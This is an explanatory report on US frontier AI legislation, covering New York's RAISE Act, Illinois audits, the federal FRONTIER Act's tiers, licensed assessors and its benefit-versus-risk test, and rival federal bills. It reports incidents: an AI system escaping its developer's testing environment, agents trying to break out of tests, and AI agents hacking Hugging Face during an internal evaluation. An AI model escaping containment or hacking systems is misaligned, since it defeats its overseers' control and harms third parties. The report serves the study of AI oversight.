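A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the state's administrative costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and main owners. Privately held companies must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while publicly traded companies must list only those with 50 percent or more.

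The registration gives officials a list of the companies they supervise and a contact at each one. It resembles a license to operate but involves no judgment about safety. Illinois copied the requirement, with a fine of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's power to write rules could matter more. The final version of RAISE, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, gives this power to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). RAISE also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten framework subjects, a phrase that California's text lacks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' framework requirements as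 identical. Still, the office could use the phrase in its rules to demand more than general statements. Bullock accepts that this is possible in theory.

### California's laws on private assessors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about the people who assess AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to approve private organizations that would certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way for people to report misconduct. Legislators amended both bills before passing them, so the duties in the final laws may differ from these early versions.

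A register of private auditors shows who is doing the work and makes misconduct easier to trace, but it doesn't show that an auditor is competent. A licensing system can test auditors' competence first and revoke the license of any who approve everything. SB 813's original plan was closer to licensing, and it would have let the private organization judge the safeguards themselves.

Unlike the Illinois audit, certification is voluntary, so a company with poor safeguards can decline to apply. The lawsuit protection was meant to encourage companies to apply, but the more valuable the certificate is, the more reason they have to seek a lenient certifier, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely. Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system for verifiers this year but settled on a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

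### Do the disclosure duties compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, within limits. Courts are usually much stricter when a law makes a company give an opinion.

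The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against the state on this ground twice in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. An AI developer could argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion on a disputed question that it would rather not publish.

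One reply is that the frontier laws let the company state its own opinion. A developer that thinks its model poses no catastrophic risk can write that, and the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. *X Corp.* also concerned politically charged categories of speech, while a model's ability to help make a nerve agent is a technical matter, even if experts disagree about how to measure it. The confidentiality of reports that go only to the state is a weaker defense, because the assessments in *NetChoice* were also meant for officials.

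Release dates and incident reports look fairly safe on this reasoning, and risk summaries look most vulnerable. If a court struck down the summary requirement, much of SB 53 could survive, because the law's other parts remain in force when one part is invalid.

### Do they burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively. A developer trains one model and sells it across the country, so it can't realistically write a safety framework for New York alone, and an Illinois auditor will examine decisions that managers made in San Francisco. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", and critics of state regulation object to roughly that effect.

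The Supreme Court weakened this objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court let the law stand and rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls conduct elsewhere. A challenger to the frontier laws would probably have to show that they favor local companies, which they don't appear to do, or that their burdens clearly outweigh their local benefits.

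The burden is modest as long as the laws stay this similar. At the December panel in Washington, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned of conflicting state rules. Keith reported that Schruers's example was online age checks, where laws can require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so. The frontier laws don't conflict in this way. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent within 24, meets all three deadlines. Schruers's objection would be stronger if more states passed laws with different definitions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill there that covers safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

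All three state laws also allow for a federal standard. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois can accept a federal law in place of its whole Act, but only if that law also requires comparable independent audits.

### Can states run these programs?

Bullock, whose article the Institute for Law & AI published, supports the state laws and thinks the Illinois audit provisions are well designed, but he doubts that Illinois can make them work. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", but it gives no state agency explicit power to write rules clarifying those phrases.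 Bullock expects that, over time, little except the possibility of a lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring an auditor who approves everything.

The Illinois conflict-of-interest rules address only part of this problem. They stop a company from paying more for a favorable report, but they don't stop it from hiring a different auditor the next year. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, and those audits are still useful. But American accountants who audit public companies work to detailed standards and are overseen by a national board that inspects them and can bar them from the work, while frontier AI auditors have no such standards or board.

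The lack of standards looks like the more serious problem, since even an impartial auditor needs something to measure the company against. Schruers, who represents the industry, said on the December panel that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Fiefia said that Utah legislators were still considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

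Bullock argues more broadly that complex technical regulation takes years of practice, and that the federal government has far more money, expertise and legal authority to do it than any state. He also applies this to New York, where a financial regulator would supervise software companies based mostly in California. New York is somewhat better placed than that suggests, because its Department of Financial Services has written detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers and can use fees from large AI developers to pay for specialist staff. But the department licenses those banks and insurers, which gives it more power over them than RAISE gives it over AI developers.

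The federal advantage also might not materialize. Bullock acknowledges that the Commerce Department might not prioritize the job and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

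## How would the FRONTIER Act work?

The FRONTIER Act would sort companies that train frontier models into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending, with more duties in each higher tier. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to follow a published safety framework and hire an outsider to check that they do. Only very large developers would have to let a licensed assessor judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

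### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It is based on the first title of their June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The sponsors kept the draft's central idea, a system of government-licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), but changed much of the rest.

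| | June discussion draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Has begun training a frontier model; over $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Has begun training a frontier model |
| Highest tier | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Outside review | IVO checks both compliance and adequacy every six months | Annual compliance audit for large developers; IVO assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
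| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regulator | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Expiry of the frontier duties | After three years | None |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June system's transparency and IVO sections would have lapsed after three years. Large developers would have had a year to publish their first frameworks, so the duties would have run for about two years unless Congress renewed them. Few people would set up an assessment business for such a short period. The July bill makes both the duties and its limits on state law permanent.

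The loss of the whistleblower section matters less than it seems because the June version protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock had already criticized that version because state laws, including California's, protect those employees too. Obernolte also sponsors a separate whistleblower bill, H.R. 3460.

### Three tiers

A company of any size enters the lowest tier when it begins training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending. This spending includes training, modifying, securing and evaluating models. OpenAI would pass the $10 billion threshold on research computing alone if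 Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 are right.

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, which produces some odd results. The table applies the tests to five invented companies that have each trained a frontier model.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with rich investors | $30 million | $12 billion | Lowest |
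| Young company with its first customers | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large |
| Fast-growing laboratory | $4 billion | $40 billion | Large |
| Established AI company | $8 billion | $11 billion | Very large |
| Conglomerate with a small AI team | $900 billion | $800 million | Lowest |

The research laboratory spends ten times as much as the young company but would have far fewer duties. It would not need a safety framework, an audit or an assessment. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this a loophole and proposes that meeting either test should be enough to classify a developer as very large. The June draft tested only revenue, so the laboratory would not have counted as a frontier developer at all.

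King's remedy would close the gap, but it would also put the conglomerate in the highest tier because of its huge revenue, despite its modest AI program. A test based on spending alone would treat both companies more sensibly. It would also fit Franklin's stated reason for the tiers, which was to tie coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" and leave smaller innovators alone. A company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor, even if it has no customers yet.

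A developer's total includes the revenue and spending of its affiliates. Read literally, the bill defines affiliates as only those companies linked through an intermediary, so a laboratory's direct parent might not count, but the drafters presumably meant to include direct control. Developers apply the tests on the first day of each month, and one that newly qualifies for a higher tier generally has at least 90 days to comply.

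### Duties of every frontier developer

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A modification is substantial if it changes the model's deployment enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include publishing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes).

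The report must include basic facts about the model and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the company made under its safety framework. But companies in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so the research laboratory in the table could comply with a report that contains no risk assessment.

A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety or national security. It must justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version, which the June draft did not require. If it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it can delay publishing the report but must give it to the Under Secretary by the time of the release.

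A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. These incidents include any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody is hurt. The state laws don't require developers to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to injury or death.

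When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill words this as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so it's unclear whether the developer must also report the incident to the Under Secretary.

Houchin argued for the bill by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said. The bill would probably bring such an escape to the government's attention, although it doesn't define loss of control and a developer might argue that a brief escape doesn't qualify. The public might still not hear of it, because incident reports would be confidential and the Under Secretary's annual summary for Congress, due from January 2028, would be anonymized and aggregated.

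### What large developers must add

Within a year of enactment, a large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers all its frontier models. The framework has to address much the same subjects as the ones required by the state laws.

The main difference is that the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. This is meant to ensure that a company could no longer count on satisfying the law with a page of generalities. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the section that requires companies to have frameworks doesn't refer to those requirements, and its penalties apply only to violations of that section. A court might well read the two provisions together, but adding a sentence to the bill would ensure that it did.

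Large developers must also register with the Under Secretary. A company without a current disclosure statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Noncompliance can cost $10,000 a day, ten times the Illinois fine. As in New York and Illinois, registration involves no judgment about safety.

Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule, a large developer must send her a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The June draft created a channel for such reports but set no schedule. It also required frameworks to explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but the July bill dropped that requirement. The public might therefore learn less about how the company handles these risks, though officials would hear about them more regularly.

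### Auditing compliance, assessing adequacy

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model's ability to help with a biological weapon and to hold back any model that scores above 80 percent. An auditor who checks compliance would ask whether the company ran the test and held back the models that scored above the limit. An assessor who judges adequacy would also ask whether the test measures anything useful, whether 80 percent is too high, and whether the safeguards on the released models work. King compares the audit to glancing at an essay to confirm that the student answered the question, and the assessment to the much harder work of grading the argument.

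A large developer must hire a compliance auditor every year. The provision closely follows the Illinois one, including its rules on conflicts of interest.

The bill also repeats the main weakness of the Illinois audit, its vague standards for auditors, who don't need a license. The Under Secretary can regulate the format of the audit reports but has no explicit power to set standards for the audits themselves. Under the June draft, a licensed IVO would have checked compliance as well as adequacy. Bullock preferred that draft to the Illinois law because a federal agency could license the auditors and write rules for their work, an advantage the July bill gives up for compliance audits.

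Very large developers need a licensed IVO in addition to the annual audit. The assessment then proceeds on a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO examines the framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months.
2. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften the findings first. The report lists any deficiencies and recommends corrective actions.
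3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
4. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

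If the IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model is more capable than it thought, it must file a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait for the next cycle. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident. If the IVO finds inadequate safeguards that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours so that he can consider an emergency order.

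These requirements would not take effect soon. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license. If the first license came six months after the rules, developers would not need an IVO until about two years after enactment, and the first report could take another six months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the IVO market will take years to set up, while the limits on state law would apply immediately.

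### When do benefits outweigh catastrophic risk?

The IVO judges whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L the loss it would cause, the safeguards pass when

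B > p × L

In a hypothetical case, a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits while on the market, and the catastrophe being assessed is a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the loss is $1 trillion. The safeguards then pass if the probability of the attack is below 1 percent, because 1 percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion.

| Estimated probability | Expected loss | Result if benefits are $10 billion | Result if benefits are $1 billion |
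|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.5 billion | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | Pass | Fail |
| 3% | $30 billion | Fail | Fail |

No AI-assisted attack on this scale has happened, so the assessor can't take the probability from past cases. Competent people could defend any of the three estimates, and the verdict depends on which one the assessor uses. The benefits are also open to dispute, as the last column shows. If customers could get nine-tenths of the value from an older, safer model, an assessor could count either all the value they receive from the new model ($10 billion) or only the value it adds ($1 billion). The bill doesn't specify which is right.

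Even with agreed numbers, the test can excuse a company from taking cheap precautions because it compares total benefits with total risk. The model in the example passes at a probability of 0.5 percent. A $1 million safeguard that halved that probability would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion, but the company would not need it to pass. A standard that required each additional safeguard worth its cost would require this one.

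The test also sets no upper limit on risk if the benefits are large enough. If the same model were worth $100 billion, its safeguards would pass even with a 5 percent chance of killing 100,000 people. Every kind of benefit seems to count, perhaps including the developer's profits, but harm counts only if it meets the definition of catastrophic risk, so an incident that injured 40 people and did little property damage would not count.

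Comparing benefits and risks still has advantages. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might keep every capable model off the market, and any fixed limit on the probability would have the same problem with estimates. The comparison at least requires someone to write the estimates down, so others can challenge them. The bill also requires safeguards adequate to "ensure" that the benefits outweigh the risks, which a cautious assessor could take as a reason to demand a wide margin.

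The Under Secretary could remove much of the arbitrariness through her rules. She must set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could specify how to value a life, which benefits to count and how to deal with disagreement among experts. Without such rules, a developer could pick the assessor with the lowest estimate of p.

Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to AI companies, which have strong incentives to release their models. This is only partly true for very large developers, because an IVO judges the safeguards itself and the government sees its judgment. But the IVO doesn't approve releases, and the company can release a model before the next assessment. In the two lower tiers, nobody outside the company has to apply the test.

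### Licensing the assessors

To get a license, an organization must submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will follow up on corrective actions, and how it will keep its methods current. The Under Secretary must find that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Subcontractors must meet the same obligations, and the IVO remains responsible for their work.

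She must revoke the license if the IVO loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or relies on obsolete methods. She must also revoke it if a model that the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer failed to carry it out. The July bill added this exception. Under the June draft, an IVO could have lost its license over a danger it had correctly identified and the developer had ignored.

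That incentive competes with a commercial one, since the developer chooses the IVO and presumably pays it. The bill itself bans compliance auditors from having financial interests or charging fees that depend on the result, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, even though IVOs' judgments matter more. Those rules must cover an IVO's funding and its independence from the industry. Independence will be hard to define for a business whose only compulsory customers are a handful of AI companies, because an IVO with so few clients can't easily afford to lose one.

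King expects competition among assessors to help. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. King argues that no developer will want an assessor with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough assessor may be slower and more expensive than a lax one, so this preference could reward lax firms. That leaves the threat of revocation as the main safeguard. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on whether the IVO market is competitive and independent. Those reports should at least reveal whether IVOs are competing by lowering their standards.

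Lawsuits would add very little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, and neither could the family of someone killed because an assessor was careless. Legally, an IVO that followed the bill and the applicable rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

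The sponsors borrowed this scheme from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The June draft still contained a stray reference to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. Some protection is reasonable, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor and few insurers would cover the risk. But immunity for negligence removes a reason to be careful that most professionals have. The immunity does not cover compliance auditors or developers, so victims could still bring claims against a developer that hires a lenient IVO.

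All of this depends on an office that the bill barely establishes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists the new Under Secretary's many tasks and notes that a single definition establishes the post. That definition provides only that the secretary of commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The bill authorizes no budget, and the fees it lets the Under Secretary collect are meant to cover the cost of registration. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, along with fees from IVOs and large developers and special authority to hire technical staff. Without staff who can judge testing plans, the Under Secretary would have to accept applicants' claims without checking them.

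### Penalties and state attorneys general

A developer that violates the transparency and reporting section faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Publishing a framework 60 days late could therefore cost a developer $60 million. California caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million in total. The federal penalties also apply to developers in the lowest tier, while the main penalty clauses in the three state laws apply only to large developers.

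The same daily maximum applies when a very large developer fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, withholds a required response or misrepresents something important in its report to the Under Secretary. The list of penalized provisions seems to contain a mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which a developer can't violate, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep their records for five years.

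The U.S. attorney general, and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, could sue for penalties and for a court order to comply. States would lose much of their power to write frontier AI rules but gain a role in enforcing the federal ones. That role would matter most if the federal administration had little interest in enforcing them.

Federal enforcement takes priority over state enforcement. A state must notify the U.S. attorney general, normally before it sues, and the attorney general can intervene. If the attorney general brings a separate case over the same violations, the state can't start its own, and any existing state case is paused. That case can resume only if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company might therefore file first and settle on lenient terms, though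 the courts would have to decide whether a settlement permanently barred the state's case.

### Must a developer fix what the assessor finds?

Bullock objected mainly that the June draft's audit section lacked a clear way to enforce an auditor's findings. The government could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but a developer that did both might not have to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations.

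The July bill partly addresses this. The June draft required developers to describe the corrective actions they had taken, "if any", and the July bill removes "if any". Both versions require the IVO's signed opinion on the developer's response, but the July bill sets separate deadlines for the response and the opinion. It also refers to "corrective action obligations under this section", which suggests that the drafters believed the section creates such obligations.

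The bill penalizes late, missing and dishonest responses to an IVO's recommendations, but no provision in the House text plainly requires a company to carry them out. Suppose an IVO reports that a company's model weights are poorly protected and recommends new security hardware within three months. On day 14 the company replies that it intends to study the matter, and on day 21 the IVO writes that this response is inadequate. By day 30 the company has sent the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and published a redacted report. The company has now met every deadline and responded honestly, but it has not bought the hardware.

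The rule on IVO licenses supports the same conclusion. It covers cases where a developer fails "to implement such corrective actions", and the only consequence it specifies is that the IVO keeps its license.

Officials would have a few indirect ways to apply pressure. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check on progress, and state attorneys general would see the findings. If the company wrote the recommendation into its framework, it would have to comply or pay penalties, but it could decline to add it. The Under Secretary could also try to make acting on an IVO's findings a minimum requirement for frameworks. The bill requires her to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might support such a requirement. But that phrase appears in a list of rules about overseeing IVOs. A nearly identical phrase was in the June draft when Bullock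 warned that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that stretch general language. He wanted an explicit enforcement provision, and the July bill still doesn't have one.

That leaves a gap when safeguards are inadequate but the danger is not yet imminent, because the secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order only once it is. Fathom, which supports the bill, lists this gap as a priority to fix and wants the government to be able to push companies to correct known weaknesses early. Bullock nevertheless thinks better of the bill than of the June draft, which he called "net-negative as written", mostly because of its broad limits on state law. King quotes him as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

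## What would the rival federal bills do differently?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer never needs permission to release a model. Even if an assessor finds the developer's safeguards inadequate, the company can keep selling the model unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order. A revision by Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, would tighten that supervision. Other members of Congress want the government to test or approve models before release, and the most restrictive proposals would ban some models. Several of these plans have no bill text yet, so their terms could change a good deal.

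| Proposal | What it applies to | Who would run it | What a developer would need before release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Office of AI Security | No approval, but closer supervision | Summary only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Participation in federal testing | Introduced September 2025 |
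| American AI Security Act | Foundation models covered by new Commerce Department rules | Commerce Department and National Security Agency | A government review and, usually, the changes it recommends | Introduced November 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI and superintelligence | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Federal approval, which superintelligence could never get | Introduced September 2026 |
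| Human Control Over AI Act | Models capable of improving themselves | Not yet public | Federal guardrails already in place | Planned |
| SANDBOX Act | Companies that want relief from federal rules | White House science office | Nothing new | Introduced September 2025 |
| Sen. Blackburn's draft | AI developers | Federal Trade Commission and courts | No approval, but reasonable care | Draft |

### Closer supervision

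Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in force. She published a section-by-section summary of it on November 19, 2026. A week later she had not released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Several of the changes answer criticisms of the July bill. That bill creates an Under Secretary in a single definition and gives the position no budget, while the revision would set up an Office of AI Security. The revision would also let officials issue binding corrective orders. For instance, they could order a fix from the company in the earlier example, which answered its assessor on time but never bought the security hardware the assessor recommended.

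The government would also assign evaluators, whereas the July bill lets developers choose their own. An evaluator that can't lose a client over a harsh report has much less to gain from being lenient.

The assessor would then depend on the officials who hand out the work. An administration could assign the harshest evaluator to a company it disliked and the mildest to a friendlier one. The administration's disputed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 make this worry plausible. Choosing at random from a list of qualified evaluators would remove much of that discretion.

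Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized the July bill's slow start, wants the government to evaluate models at first. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it proposes gradually handing the work to government-approved private assessors, but only if a healthy market for them develops. In the final stage of its more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), officials would assign one accredited verifier to each area of risk. Starting with government evaluators would avoid the wait for a first licensed assessor, but only if the government could hire enough people who know how to test frontier models.

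Trahan also adds near-miss reporting. If an AI agent tries to break out of a test environment and a filter stops it, the developer has not lost control of the model, so the July bill would probably not require a report. Yet the attempt shows that the model will try to escape, and the next filter may not stop it. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near collisions because there are far more of them to learn from than crashes. Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult, because a company that runs thousands of tests designed to provoke bad behavior will see many failed attempts, and requiring a report on each would bury the serious ones.

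Trahan's revision would also cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people taking part. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. ARI's version would have developers report on the automation of their AI research every three months and whenever it changed materially. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." If models also do most of the work on their successors, fewer people will understand how the next model was made. Officials would at least learn from the disclosures how far this had gone, though disclosure would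 not slow it down.

Two other proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of one in November. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the other in July. Warner's version would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process to test and verify models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. That prohibition would need an exception for researchers, who use such software to test whether the controls work.

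Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington has published a framework centered on prompt reporting of incidents. The reports would cover loss of control, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He also sponsors a separate bill on emergency shutdowns.

### Testing or approval before release

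Proposals to license AI developers predate the state laws. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have had to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The framework had no compute threshold, so the oversight body would have had to decide how sophisticated a general-purpose model must be to require a license.

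Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King put forward a narrower plan in April 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and considered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Licenses would have come in tiers, so officials could have matched the terms of release to the danger instead of only approving or refusing a model. A low-risk model could have been released with open weights, while a riskier one might have gone only to vetted customers.

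The senators' bill, S. 5616 of the 118th U.S. Congress, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and extended oversight to advanced chips and cloud computing as well as models. Officials could then have learned about a large training run from the company that rented out the computers, not only from the developer. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

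Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the secretary of energy run an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, weights or training data on request. Those who released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice because its laboratories already employ people who can work with secret information about nuclear weapons.

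The bill requires developers to take part in testing but, unlike a licensing law, doesn't clearly require their models to pass. A company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly. The tests would produce evidence for Congress, and the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight. The bill goes less far on who can stop a release than the framework its sponsors wrote two years earlier.

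The newest proposal, the American AI Security Act, goes further. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to make the changes the NSA recommended before release. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

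Gottheimer's main argument is that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is persuasive for weapons, because the best test of whether a model can help with a radiological weapon may depend on facts that the government can't share with a private company. A tester who doesn't know those facts can't tell whether the model's answer is right.

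The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model after a company submits it, with a possible 30-day extension. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company could release the model.

Automatic release protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it also lets a model out when the agency fails to finish its review. If several companies submitted models in the same month, the NSA might not finish reviewing all of them, and the most complicated model would be the most likely to be released without a completed review. Without automatic release, the same companies would have to wait. Whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or delay a safe one depends on how often models turn out to be dangerous. If only one in a thousand were, keeping the rest off the market would be hard to justify. After the incidents of 2026, it is harder to assume that the rate is so low.

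A review before release would not have prevented the best-known of those incidents. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast. MeriTalk's description of the American AI Security Act does not suggest that the review would cover a model at that stage.

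Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on November 30 that would move the checks earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it proved unsafe. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with "employee-like access".

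Amodei's most unusual suggestion is a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If a company takes four months to build each model and immediately uses it to develop the next, it produces three generations a year. A three-month wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months and cut the rate to about 1.7 generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep using the previous model during the wait. The rule would also be hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company, because nobody outside can see which model wrote a piece of code.

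#### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Critics of licensing often warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. One reason to worry about it here is cost. If meeting the requirements cost $20 million a year, a company with $8 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25 percent of it, while a young rival with $60 million would spend a third. The established company might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

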